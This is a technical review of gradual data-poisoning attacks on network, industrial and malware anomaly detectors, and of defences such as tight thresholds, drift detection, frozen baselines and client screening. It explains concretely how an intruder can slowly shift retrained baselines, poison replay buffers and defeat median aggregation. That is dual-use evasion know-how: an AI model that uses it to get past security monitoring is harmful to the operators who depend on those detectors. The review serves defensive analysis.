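Three changes made poisoning harder, the most convincing of which was lowering the threshold. A threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false positives on SWaT, so the usual test value of 0.2 was four times as high as it needed to be. As with the radius of the centroid detector, a tighter limit forces the attacker to take smaller steps over a longer distance. For attack 7, every sequence length had a threshold below which poisoning failed.

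Longer sequences helped against poisoning on SWaT and lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, by at most 2.6%. They helped less consistently elsewhere. On artificial signals, back-gradient optimisation hid attacks of magnitude 0.9 from detectors with sequences of 12 readings or more, but only attacks of magnitude 0.6 from a detector with sequences of two.

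The researchers also ran two detectors side by side, one with sequences of 2 readings and one with 22, and raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. To hide an attack of magnitude 0.5, interpolation needed 8 samples against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone and 62 against the pair. The attack still succeeded against the pair, which the researchers tested only on artificial signals.

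### Contaminated network traffic

Tests of neural detectors on network traffic have mostly examined what happens when ordinary attacks get into the training data. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Contamination* (Madani and Vlajic, 2018) compares an autoencoder with a PCA-based detector. According to the slides of their talk, *Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* (2018), each detector trains on normal records and then classifies a new batch of normal and malicious ones. Some of the records it confidently accepts go into the training set for the next round, so any attack it misses can contaminate the next baseline.

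The autoencoder was over 15% more accurate than the PCA detector, and its detection rate stayed steadier through the retraining. Contamination of its training set stayed just below 2%. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a neural detector and PCA. The autoencoder did better partly because it missed fewer attacks to begin with, so fewer attacks entered its training set. The comparison used a plain PCA classifier, so it doesn't show how an autoencoder would compare with ANTIDOTE.

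*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) mixed randomly chosen attack records into the training data of six neural detectors. With 12% contamination on the old KDD Cup dataset, the F1 score of a plain autoencoder fell from 93.8% to 69.9%. DAGMM, which combines an autoencoder with an estimate of how common each input is, fell from 93.8% to 40.7%. DUAD, which repeatedly regroups its training data and discards groups that vary too much, fell only from 96.6% to 88.0%. On a harder dataset from 2018, however, DUAD fell from 67.5% to 43.7%, because many of the attacks resemble normal traffic and are difficult to discard. The evaluation used labelled attacks to set each alarm threshold, so an operator without such labels would probably get lower scores. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) also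 reports significant losses for six detectors, under contamination it describes as inadvertent.

Random contamination is a weaker test than deliberate poisoning. An attacker who can choose the data could always choose the random sample, so the best attack does at least as much damage. A detector that withstands 5% random contamination may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses the 5%. For example, suppose a centroid detector has 1,000 training points, and 50 of them are malicious and lie at the edge of the ball. If the malicious points lie in random directions, they largely cancel out and typically move the centre by about 0.007 radii. If they all lie in the same direction, they move it by 0.05 radii, about seven times as far.

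The 2022 evaluation includes a partial demonstration. Contaminating the 2018 dataset with 5% mixed attacks made the autoencoder better at detecting some kinds of attack. With only traffic from bots (hijacked computers under remote control), 1% was enough to make it miss that attack completely, even though this was ordinary attack traffic that nobody had optimised. However, the traffic went straight into the training set, whereas a detector with self-filtering might have rejected it.

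### Detectors from 2026

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) discusses the poisoning of a detector built on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The detector keeps learning after deployment and stores selected past examples for later updates, so one corrupted example can do harm repeatedly. One attack the paper discusses is label flipping, in which the attacker marks malicious examples as harmless or the reverse. This requires access to the labels, so it doesn't work against a detector that learns from unlabelled traffic.

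*Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) also describes the gradual attack on an autoencoder, in a scenario involving greenhouses and indoor farms. The detector retrains on a rolling window because plants grow and heating needs change with the seasons. After enough gradual poisoning, it would miss even a harmful spike in humidity. The paper doesn't specify how long this would take, saying only "N weeks".

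## Can a system tell gradual poisoning from ordinary drift?

Some systems retrain on a fixed schedule, as NIDES did every night. Others retrain when a drift detector signals that the data have changed enough to make it worthwhile. A drift detector is a statistical test for change in the data or in a model's errors. Poisoning changes the baseline, so such a test might detect it.

### Measuring the gaps between errors

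The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) monitors a classifier's mistakes. It counts how many events pass between one error and the next, and keeps a running average p of these gaps and their standard deviation s. Menelaus, an open-source library of drift detectors, computes the ratio

(p + 2s) / (p_max + 2s_max),

where the denominator holds the highest values so far. The ratio falls when errors come closer together. By default, datadriftR's *EDDM*, a version for the R programming language, gives a warning below 0.95 and a drift signal below 0.9, once it has counted 30 errors.

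Suppose a model gets 2% of events wrong, at random. The gaps between errors average 50 events with a standard deviation of about 50, so p + 2s is about 150, and drift is signalled when it falls below 135. If the error rate rises to 2.2%, p + 2s settles at about 136 and there is no signal. If the rate doubles to 4%, the signal comes slowly, because the averages still include the old gaps. After 1,000 errors at the old rate, it takes roughly 380 errors at the new rate, or 9,500 events, to trigger the signal.

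EDDM therefore misses changes below a certain size. If its statistics restart with every retrained model, which is a natural choice because a new model makes different errors, it also misses larger changes that happen slowly enough. The error rate can then rise by 10% between restarts without a signal, and after ten such rises the model makes 2.6 times as many errors.

Gradual poisoning may not even produce errors that EDDM can count, because someone must first establish that a prediction was wrong. A poisoned anomaly detector accepts the chaff, and an intrusion it misses is treated as normal traffic unless an investigator finds it later. False alarms are more likely to be recognized as errors because staff investigate them, but on Abilene they became rarer as the chaff increased. EDDM raises an alert only when errors become more frequent, so it would not have raised one there.

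### Comparing old data with new

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) can monitor the data directly, without labels. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess how fast their data change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and compares the averages of an older and a newer part, trying different places to divide them. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the oldest values until no such difference remains. For values between 0 and 1, the basic threshold is

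ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

where n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their sum and δ is the tolerated probability of a false signal.

Suppose ADWIN monitors the load on a network link, as a fraction of capacity, every five minutes with δ = 0.002. If memory limits the window to one week, or 2,016 readings, the averages of the two halves must differ by at least 0.123 for ADWIN to detect a change. A steady climb produces that difference only if the load rises by about 25 percentage points a week, so ADWIN misses slower climbs.

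Without a limit, the window grows until ADWIN can detect the climb. At one percentage point a week this takes about nine weeks, though versions that account for the data's variance can be quicker. ADWIN then discards the oldest readings, which contain the least chaff. From then on it keeps about nine weeks of data, and the window's average rises with the load.

Comparing new data with a fixed starting point avoids this problem. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) scores the stability of traffic features this way. The score combines a feature's change since the previous step with its cumulative divergence from its initial state, so a feature that drifts slowly and steadily does not count as stable. The paper uses the score to choose features before training, but the same comparison would flag the invented host whose uploads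 grow by 20% a week, along with any host whose traffic grows because the business is growing.

### When the signal lets the poison in

A drift signal can also help the attacker. As Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) explain in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, drift detectors usually signal at two levels. At the warning level, the system starts storing recent data and training a new model on it in the background. At the drift level, the new model replaces the old one. An attacker who triggers the signal has therefore supplied some of the new model's training data.

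Retraining whenever a drift detector signals can undo the protection that self-filtering gives against crude attacks. With self-filtering, the invented host's limit stays at 15 GB after a sudden jump to 25 GB a day, unless a person overrides it. A drift detector can automate that override. If it signals after a week at 25 GB and the system retrains on that week, the new limit is 37.5 GB. The intruder still has to avoid being stopped during a week of alarms, but no longer needs to raise the traffic gradually.

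*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a network intrusion detector that updates its model when it detects drift. The paper's threat model includes attackers who imitate natural changes to evade detection but explicitly excludes adversarial drift.

### A detection threshold in simulated robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured how slow a drift has to be to escape notice. The experiments used four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each robot, a neural network called a world model learned to predict the next sensor readings from the current ones and the robot's action. The residual was the squared prediction error. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, and from step 300 Hong added a false offset to the velocity readings. The offset either grew by ε at every step or followed a sine wave of height ε.

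Hong tried three families of detector, each with several settings.

| Detector family | What it monitors | When it signals |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score | Moving average of the prediction error | 2 to 4 standard deviations above normal, for 1 to 20 steps in a row |
| Variance | Variance of the error over 50 steps | 2 to 5 standard deviations above normal, for 5 windows in a row |
| Percentile | The error itself, without smoothing | Above the 95th or 99th percentile of normal errors, within a 5-step window |

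With the growing offset, the detection rate rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a narrow range of ε. All three families showed this pattern, but the threshold varied. For the z-score detector, it lay between 0.0001 and 0.001 on the four-legged Ant robot and between 0.007 and 0.012 on the one-legged Hopper. A formula based on the detector's settings predicted the threshold well for most individual robots but poorly across robots, so an operator would have to measure the threshold for each system. The size of the world model hardly mattered, because the z-score measures errors relative to their normal scatter.

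The threshold depends on speed partly because the episodes are short. An offset that grows by 0.0003 per step reaches 0.21 in the remaining 700 steps, and one that grows half as fast would need 1,400 steps to reach the same size. Hong's detectors compare the errors with a baseline fixed before the drift began, so a slower offset would probably trigger them eventually. If the baseline were retrained during the drift, it could follow the offset, and the detectors might never trigger.

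No detector detected the sine wave, even at ε = 0.5. Hong explains that positive and negative offsets cancel out, and concludes that the prediction error contains no information about periodic drift. This conclusion seems too strong, because squared errors cannot cancel. The wave's small size may also have made it harder to detect, since at the same ε the growing offset ends up 700 times as large as the wave's peak. But size can't be the whole explanation, because on Ant the most sensitive settings detected a growing offset that had reached only about 0.07 by the end.

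A standard way to catch slow change is a cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which adds up small deviations until the total is large. In Hong's experiments, its false positive rate exceeded 95% even without drift, because the prediction errors were already unstable.

Hong's study has no attacker and no retraining, and all the drift is synthetic. Its thresholds therefore say little about how fast someone could poison a network detector. Hopper also shows that detection can come too late. With ε at 0.05 it fell over 25 steps after the drift began, on average, and no detector had signalled. (It was unstable anyway, falling in about half the episodes with almost no drift.)

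### Drift detectors that screen malware

A drift detector can also assess individual files. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes attacks on a system in which a neural network classifies programs as malicious or harmless. A drift detector then ranks a month's new programs by how badly they fit the training data, and an analyst usually examines the 500 worst. Malware gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and the drift detector does not rank it among the 500.

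They tested two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE compresses a program's features with an autoencoder and measures the distance to the average of each class, much as the centroid detector does. Transcendent compares the program with the training samples of its predicted class and calculates the share that fit the class no better than the program does.

The system adds the most drifted programs to its training data, which lets an attacker influence what it learns. The attacker adds a fixed pattern of features to harmless programs and uploads them to a platform where the victim collects samples. The analyst correctly labels them harmless. The retrained classifier associates the pattern with harmless software, and the attacker then adds the pattern to his malware. He knows only 10% of the original training data and designs the pattern using his own models.

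The strongest pattern got all the Windows test malware past the classifier after the attacker had added 100 poisoned programs, but it did the same without poisoning, so this result doesn't show what the poison contributed. The poison's effect is visible with a weaker pattern, which got 77.7% of the malware through without poisoning and 85.5% after the attacker had added 1,000 poisoned programs.

More poison could make the attack less successful against the classifier and drift detector together. This happened with CADE, and with Transcendent when it used an autoencoder. Yang and colleagues explain that an autoencoder has to keep the poisoned programs apart to reproduce them, and because there is little space near the centre of the harmless class, it moves programs with the pattern outwards, including the malware. In one test, with a small autoencoder that compresses each program to eight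 numbers, the average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned programs to 2.33 with 1,000. With a larger autoencoder that uses 128 numbers, the same increase in poison slightly reduced the distance, so a defender can't rely on this effect.

The victim in these tests retrains once, and every program added in that update is poisoned. Neither drift detector has been tested against many small doses. CADE's reference point is an average of its training samples, so retraining could move it just as it moves the centroid detector's centre.

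### EDDM on a poisoned IoT stream

In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) checked whether EDDM signals coincide with poisoned data. They trained five online classifiers on traffic records from an Internet of Things (IoT) network and poisoned from 0% to 100% of the training records. One attack replaced labels at random, and the other shifted each feature by up to 10% of its range.

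None of EDDM's signals coincided with a poisoned record when the labels were false, and at most one per run did when the features were shifted, even in a run with 24 signals. EDDM also signalled on clean data. With one classifier, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, it signalled 13 times with no poison, 13 times with 40% of the labels changed and 10 times with all of them changed.

These counts are hard to interpret as a test of EDDM. In the run with 24 signals, 40% of the records were poisoned, so about ten signals should have coincided with poison by chance. With every training record poisoned, every signal raised on those records would have to coincide with poison. The researchers may have recorded the signals on data other than the data they poisoned.

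EDDM also seems to have been responding to the order in which the two classes appeared. In many runs the classifier had an accuracy of 94.2% and a precision of 88.8%, the scores a model gets if it assigns every record to the more common class. All of these runs had 13 signals, whether or not there was poison. All the runs with an accuracy of 5.8%, the score for always choosing the rarer class, had 10 signals. Nwokoye and colleagues warn against treating a drift signal as proof of poisoning, and their results support that warning.

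### Models that train on their own predictions

EDDM needs true labels to detect errors, and labelling takes analysts' time. Some malware detectors avoid this work by training on their own predictions, called pseudo-labels. *DroidEvolver* (2019) introduced an Android malware detector that combines the votes of five simple models and updates itself with pseudo-labels, without human involvement.

Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) retested the system in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, after removing sources of bias from the original evaluation. They found flaws in how the system produced and used pseudo-labels, and its performance soon deteriorated as it poisoned itself.

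In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives each program a score. Harmless programs average 0, malware averages 10, and the classifier sets its boundary halfway between the two averages, at 5. A new kind of malware then appears with scores around 4, and the classifier labels it harmless. If these samples make up half the harmless class at the next update, that class's average rises to 2 and the boundary moves to 6. Malware that scores 5.5, which the classifier used to catch, is now labeled harmless too.

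Kan and colleagues proposed a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, but *MORPH* (2024) found that its updates still lowered the F1 score by 2.65% compared with not updating the models. In the same study, having people label some samples reduced the self-poisoning. *ADAPT* (2025) uses pseudo-labels but adjusts how confident a prediction must be before it counts as one. *LFreeDA* (2025) trains a model from scratch each period on old labelled data and new unlabelled data, so that errors do not pass from one model to the next.

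Self-filtering is a form of self-training with a single label, because the detector assumes that everything it did not flag is normal. In DroidEvolver, the ordinary evolution of malware was enough to start the damage. A gradual poisoner supplies misleading samples deliberately. A stricter confidence requirement would probably force the attacker to take smaller steps, as a smaller radius does with the centroid detector, but the detector would still learn from samples that met the requirement.

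### Adversarial drift

Korycki and Krawczyk use the term adversarial drift for poisoning that imitates or interferes with real drift, and they distinguish two types. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker injects separate corrupted examples, possibly from several sources. These don't cause a false drift signal, but they can slow or distort the model's adaptation to a real change. In concept-based poisoning, the examples form a coherent group that looks like a genuine new pattern, so outlier filters miss them. They can cause a false drift signal, or cancel out the model's adaptation to a real change by pulling it in the opposite direction.

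Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing drift detectors cannot recognise either type because they only measure how much two sets of data differ. Their alternative is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a compressed form. It processes labelled examples in small batches, computes the average reconstruction error for each batch, and fits a line to recent averages to detect changes in the error. A modified training method limits the influence of corrupted examples. They report high robustness on streams with full labels and on streams with few.

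The design relies on the assumption that poison makes up a small part of the data and may come periodically, while real drift becomes increasingly common. Gradual poisoning doesn't fit this description, because the attacker's chaff also increases from week to week and can make up all the data on a stolen account.

### When poison and honest change look the same

Michel and colleagues formally define a drift detector as a function that takes n observations with their times and returns 0 or 1. If poisoning and ordinary drift produce the same observations, the function must return the same answer for both.

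The same reasoning covers records that are merely similar. Let P be the probability distribution of the records that honest growth produces, and Q the distribution under poisoning. For any test,

Q(alarm) − P(alarm) ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. If the attacker imitates growth perfectly, this distance is zero, and a test that catches 90% of poisoning also flags 90% of honest growth. Nor does the record change the odds. If one such climb in a thousand is an attack, then an operator who sees a climb still has only a one-in-a-thousand reason to suspect one. Collecting more observations of the same kind can make it certain that the data have changed, but it won't reveal the cause.

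In practice, the attacker may not be able to imitate ordinary drift so well. Michel and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter traffic only in ways that still let the attack work. On Abilene, for instance, the chaff affected the links along a single route, while traffic from new business might have spread over many. Measuring more aspects of the traffic can therefore help distinguish poisoning from drift. But chaff is less constrained than the intrusion, because it only has to arrive and enter the training data.

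### What outside information can add

To find the cause, the operator needs evidence that the attacker does not control. For the host whose uploads keep growing, a work order for a new backup job would explain the increase. The owner of a user account can say whether the activity was his, provided the operator does not contact him through that account. Records of who sent the traffic also help, since growth from hundreds of established customers is less suspicious than growth from one new client, but they are weaker evidence against an attacker who controls many machines. In an industrial plant, a separate gauge can confirm a tank's level if the attacker cannot falsify both readings.

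Later investigation can supply true labels. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (Knapińska and Furdek, 2026) describes a detector that looks for attacks on optical fibre networks and updates after every batch of, for example, 100 measurements. The paper assumes that the operator can later mark intrusions the detector missed, which requires somebody to discover them in another way. If accuracy on a batch falls below a threshold such as 90%, the system replaces some of the harmless measurements with examples of past attacks before it updates the model.

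Correct labels do not always reveal poisoning. In Yang and colleagues' malware experiments, the poisoned programs were harmless, and the analyst labelled them correctly. Knowing who had uploaded them, and why so many shared an unusual pattern, would have been more useful. An operator can also test a retrained model on known attacks before deploying it, which may reveal the damage even if its cause remains unknown.

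People can check only a limited number of examples, and Korycki and Krawczyk warn that an attacker can use up this labelling budget by sending examples that look new. Checking also takes time, and if the detector retrains before the check is finished, it will learn from the disputed data.

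## How do retraining schedules and update rules change the risk?

The retraining schedule determines how often an intruder can move the detector's baseline, and the update rule determines how far it moves each time. The schedule also limits how long an operator has to check doubtful data before the detector learns from it. Settings that slow the intruder usually also slow the detector's adaptation to legitimate changes in traffic.

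### Retraining interval and window length

The hypothetical host uploads 10 GB a day, and its alarm limit is 1.5 times the average over the training window. An intruder wants to send 25 GB a day and stays just under the limit until he can do so without raising an alarm. The last column of the table shows each schedule's drawback for the operator, measured as the number of days that false alarms continue after honest uploads double to 20 GB a day. It assumes that the increase comes right after a retraining and that there is no self-filtering.

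| Retraining | Training window | First day on which 25 GB passes | Days of false alarms after an honest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 7 days | 7 | 3 |
| Weekly | 7 days | 15 | 7 |
| Daily | 28 days | 23 | 10 |
| Weekly | 28 days | 29 | 14 |
| Every 28 days | 28 days | 57 | 28 |

Daily retraining helps the intruder because each day's uploads raise the next day's limit. With weekly retraining, he has to wait up to a week for the limit to rise. A longer averaging window reduces the effect of each day's uploads. One day at 15 GB raises a seven-day average by 0.7 GB and a 28-day average by less than 0.2 GB.

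On every schedule, the intruder needs a little over twice as many days as the legitimate change in traffic, so under this rule the operator can't delay the intruder without also delaying the legitimate change. The operator can only choose how many days of false alarms to accept in order to delay the intruder, and the delay is useful only if somebody might find the intruder by other means before it ends.

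### Weight on recent data

A plain window gives all its data equal weight and drops them once they are older than the window. NIDES instead halved the weight of each day's data every 30 days. If an intruder takes over an account and supplies all its activity from then on, his data make up half the NIDES profile after 30 days and 90% after 100. With a plain 30-day window, they make up the whole profile after 30 days.

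Once the owner has the account back, the plain window becomes the better of the two. If the owner regains the account after 30 days, the window is clean a month later. At that point the intruder's data still carry 25% of the weight in the fading profile, and they take until 100 days after the owner's return to fall to 5%. A shorter half-life speeds up both the poisoning and the recovery.

Amazon CloudWatch, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that monitors the load and health of cloud systems, lets customers choose how quickly its models adapt. *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration*, a reference page in the AWS documentation for its China regions, lists three speeds: fast, normal (the default) and slow. AWS warns that faster adaptation makes the model more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. The warning doesn't mention attackers, but it applies equally to a change somebody makes on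 purpose.

### Self-filtering and tight limits

Self-filtering protects better against gradual poisoning when the limit is tighter. If the host's limit is 1.2 times last week's average rather than 1.5 times, an intruder facing weekly retraining reaches 25 GB in the sixth week instead of the third.

A lower limit causes many more false alarms. If ordinary days scatter around 10 GB with a standard deviation of 2 GB, a limit of 12 GB flags 16% of them, or about 58 a year, compared with two a year for a limit of 15 GB. Self-filtering then adds to the false alarms by discarding the ordinary days above 12 GB, which lowers the next average to about 9.4 GB and the next limit to 11.3 GB. Leaving aside chance variation from week to week, the limit eventually settles near 10.3 GB, where 43% of ordinary days set off the alarm even without an attack.

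CloudWatch customers face a similar choice when they set how aggressively the service removes outliers before training. AWS offers minimal, moderate and strict filtering, and notes that stronger filtering can narrow the band of expected values but may also suppress legitimate spikes. A narrower band would force an attacker who poisons the data gradually to take smaller steps, but the filter would not remove the attacker's data as long as it didn't stand out as an outlier.

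### Fixed or random retraining dates

In the multi-week attacks on Abilene and on industrial detectors, the attacker could count on regular retraining. An operator could make retraining less predictable by doing it at random, for example with a chance of one in seven each night. The average interval is still a week, but an attacker who has just raised his uploads no longer knows when the detector's limit will rise. To be 95% sure that at least one retraining has happened, he has to keep his uploads at the same level for 20 nights instead of seven. If the retraining comes early in that period, it also raises the limit less, because the training window still includes older, lower traffic.

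This estimate rests on probability alone, not on an experiment. Randomising the retraining dates fits Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker may know the procedure and still not know the dates it produces. But when legitimate traffic changes, the baseline takes more than 20 nights to catch up about one time in twenty. If the detector retrains daily, there is also little left to randomise.

Random dates are also useless if the intruder can see the result of retraining. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, customers can display the current band of expected values on a graph or fetch its upper and lower limits through an API. An intruder with permission to read those values could tell when the model had changed and by how much.

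### A baseline frozen after training

Freezing the baseline after training prevents later chaff from changing what the detector treats as normal. It does not help against an intruder who was already active during training, because his behaviour becomes part of the baseline and no later clean data will dilute it.

The main drawback is the growing number of false alarms that drift causes. An operator can reduce them by monitoring a measure that legitimate growth does not affect. For example, if the detector tracked the share of uploads going to unfamiliar addresses instead of upload volume, a business that sent more to its usual partners would not trigger an alarm. An intruder who controlled one of the usual addresses could still avoid detection by sending data there.

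When a frozen baseline becomes too inaccurate, somebody has to retrain it and choose clean data again. Freezing the baseline for a year at a time gives an intruder one opportunity a year to poison the detector, compared with 52 under weekly retraining, but the effects of a successful attempt last much longer.

### Stored samples that return at every update

Some detectors combine new data with a permanent sample of old data. Neural networks need this because training them only on new attacks can make them worse at detecting earlier ones. The detector in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* keeps such a sample in a replay buffer. It is a classifier that learns from labelled traffic, not strictly an anomaly detector, but an anomaly detector could use the same kind of buffer.

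The researchers trained the detector on a public dataset of network traffic with one harmless class and seven kinds of attack. They introduced the classes in four stages, two at a time. Without a buffer, the detector ended with an accuracy of 0.52%. The last stage's two classes made up almost exactly that share of the test records, so the detector had apparently forgotten the earlier classes. With 10% of each class's training records in the buffer, accuracy was 99.94%.

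They then corrupted the buffer. In one attack, they gave every stored example a wrong label after each stage, and accuracy fell to 0.53%, even when the buffer held only 1% of the training records. The paper calls this a poison rate of 1%, but that is the share of the training data held in the buffer, and the attack relabelled all of it. Accuracy was almost the same as with no buffer, and an operator would notice either failure at once.

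The other attack was harder to detect. The researchers altered the timing of packets in some stored examples and labelled them harmless, so that the model would learn to associate this timing with harmless traffic. An attacker can produce the same pattern in real traffic by controlling when packets are sent. The model's overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but in six of nine measurements an estimated 95% to 100% of attacks with the pattern got through. The other three estimates were 150%, 199% and 220%, which are impossible for a share. The researchers attribute these to their estimator, which subtracts the errors of a clean model and divides by the number of newly altered records. In one case there were only 20 such records, so ordinary differences between two trained models could distort the ratio. In the other two, the test set still contained altered records from an earlier stage. The six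 plausible figures are good evidence that the backdoor worked, but not of its exact success rate, because they come from the same estimator.

Both attacks require write access to the buffer or control of the labelling process that feeds it. Most of the attackers considered so far could only send traffic. Such an attacker might still get examples into the buffer, because the system picks them at random within each class. If his traffic made up 5% of what the system had labelled harmless, he could expect it to make up about 5% of the harmless examples in the buffer. Those examples would be used again at every update until a random replacement removed them, whereas a sliding window would drop them on a known date. The paper did not test this route.

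### One account or many

How fast the baseline moves also depends on whose behaviour it describes. The centroid detector's limit of v/(1 − v) radii, where v is the attacker's share of the data, gives no protection to the baseline of a single stolen account. If the baseline covers 1,000 equally active accounts, an attacker who controls one of them supplies 0.1% of the data and can on average move the centre by about 0.001 radii. This comparison is an inference from the formula, and it assumes a centroid detector and 999 other accounts whose behaviour is not drifting in the attacker's direction.

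A pooled baseline is harder to move, but it describes each member less well. If the normal daily uploads of 50 hosts range from 2 GB to 40 GB, a single limit for all of them has to be above 40 GB to avoid constant alarms from the busiest. A host that normally uploads 10 GB a day can then upload 25 GB on the first day of an intrusion without raising an alarm, even if the attacker hasn't poisoned the baseline.

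Grouping similar accounts narrows the range, and a detector can also require behaviour to look normal for both the account and its peers. An intruder who has slowly retrained one account's baseline then still has to match the group. He will pass this check if the group routinely does the same thing, such as when he copies files from a stolen account in a department that copies files all day.

The attacker's share of the pool can be misleading, though, because it covers all events, while an intruder cares about a particular event that hardly anyone else produces.

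### A detector shared by thousands of computers

Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, studied this problem at the Finnish security company F-Secure. Their detector monitors which programs start which other programs. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command line, but Word starting the command line is rare and a strong sign of a malicious attachment. For a parent program A and a child program B the score is, apart from some smoothing constants,

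score = P(A starts B) / (P(A starts anything) · P(anything starts B)).

A low score means that two common programs appear together much less often than they would by chance. The detector sorts scores into ten categories of rising suspicion. Category 1 covers 90% of all launches, category 2 covers the next 9%, and each later category covers about a tenth as many launches as the one before it.

No single computer has enough data to estimate these probabilities, so each client counts its own launches over a sliding window and sends the counts to a central server, which adds them up. The attacker controls one or more clients and has seen the previous shared model. He can break into existing clients or buy licences for new ones. His clients can report any counts he likes, so he doesn't have to run the programs.

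In an invented example, there are 10 million program launches. Program A was the launcher in 100,000 of them, and program B was the program launched in 200,000. If the two were unrelated, A would have launched B about 2,000 times. It did so twice, for a score of 2/2,000, or 0.001. One client then falsely reports another 1,630 launches of B by A, a number taken from one of the F-Secure attacks. This raises the score to about 0.8 but adds less than 0.02% to the total number of launches.

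*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) reports results for 3,149 clients, one of them poisoned. When the clients' counts were simply added together, the poisoned client moved its chosen launches into categories 1 and 2. Scaling the counts to give every client equal weight did not help, and it reduced the number of false launches the attacker needed because it shrank the contributions of large honest clients.

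Taking the median protected against a single attacker, as did discarding the highest 50% of the counts. But both methods use only the counts from clients that report a given pair of programs, and no pair tested had more than five honest reporters. The median's breakdown point of 50% therefore applied to a handful of clients rather than to all 3,149. Suppose two honest clients report 1 and 2 launches and an attacker reports 1,630. The median is 2. If five attackers report 326 each instead, the median is 326. In the experiment, five attackers defeated both methods for every pair except one, which had five honest reporters, and ten attackers defeated them for that pair too.

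Another attack left the chosen launch alone and flooded the model with other rare pairs. This lowered the boundaries between categories, so the chosen launch looked less unusual and usually fell from category 6 to category 4. Using the median did not protect against even one attacker, because in most cases no other client had reported the invented pairs, so the median was simply the attacker's value.

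The robust methods also damaged the model when nobody was attacking. They changed categories so much that some rare and suspicious pairs could end up in category 1, which is what a poisoner wants. Patel concludes that they are not worth using for this detector. That conclusion depends on the data, because every reading on a backbone link contributes to the estimate and gives a robust statistic thousands of unpoisoned values to work with, whereas the important events here have two or three.

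### Screening the clients

F-Secure's own defence is a second anomaly detector, which checks each client's report before adding it to the total used to train the first. It calculates what share of the client's launches falls into each of categories 2 to 10, and how large the most frequent pair in each category is. It treats these 18 numbers as a point, fits an ellipsoid around the points of ordinary clients, and discards reports that fall outside it.

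The screen caught all 1,000 poisoned reports in each test of a single-client attack. When the researchers spread the false launches over as many as 50 clients, it missed one report out of 50 in one case and none in the others. However, the attackers did not know about the screen, and they sent all the false launches in one update. A client that raised its counts a little with each daily retraining would more closely resemble gradual poisoning.

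In the main test, about one in six of the reports the screen rejected was harmless, or roughly 180 harmless reports alongside 1,000 poisoned ones. If the screen rejected as many harmless reports with only five attackers present, just 3% of its rejections would be correct. Even so, losing a few percent of the clients to wrong rejections hardly changes the shared model.

F-Secure then trained the screen on about 250,000 reports from one week and ran it for three months without retraining, while the shared model behind it retrained every day. The screen discarded between 0.05% and 0.2% of the reports, and the rate did not climb. The researchers investigated 20 clients that the screen had rejected repeatedly. Most were servers doing maintenance or computers with new or unusual software. Three were running malicious programs for penetration tests or malware analysis, and one was broken.

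The trial is evidence that a frozen detector can work alongside one that learns. No poisoning attacks occurred during the three months, so the trial measured only false alarms. The screen was also much more lenient than in the attack tests, because the researchers told the method to expect 0.1% of its training data to be abnormal instead of 5%.

The screen was only partly frozen. It stayed accurate because it measures shares of categories whose boundaries come from the shared model, which changes daily. Poison that got past the screen could shift those boundaries and so change how the screen evaluates later reports. Nobody seems to have tested how much an attacker could influence the screen this way.

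### What vendors document

Vendors publish some of these choices for the detectors they sell.

| Product | Whose behaviour the baseline describes | Data behind it | How it updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon CloudWatch anomaly detection | One measurement, such as a server's average load | Up to two weeks | Continual evaluation and retraining, interval not stated |
| Amazon GuardDuty | Use of an AWS account; logins to databases | Learning period of up to two weeks for database logins | Continuous for account use |
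| Microsoft Sentinel behaviour analytics | A user, the user's peers and the organisation | 5 to 180 days, depending on the check | Compiled each time it is used |
| Microsoft Sentinel machine-learning rules | Users, computers or connections, depending on the rule | Typically 7 to 21 days | Interval not stated |

CloudWatch is mainly a tool for keeping systems running, but its design shows how convenient adaptation can be for an intruder. Its models include upward and downward trends. If the limit for the invented host followed the trend as well, the model would see uploads of 12 GB and then 14.4 GB, expect 16.8 GB next, and set the limit at 25.2 GB instead of 21.6 GB. The intruder could send his 25 GB in the third week after raising uploads by only 20% a week. (CloudWatch's actual formula is not public, so this is only an illustration.)

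AWS says a band may shift because a model trained on the most recent data performs better than the current one. This rule is sensible when only faults and business growth cause change. During an attack, however, the recent data include the poison, and a model that has learned the poison will predict them better than a clean one. AWS also says that after a sudden change, the bands can take up to several hours to adapt to the new level, and alarms continue in the meantime. Even a crude attack might therefore succeed if nobody responds to the alarms.

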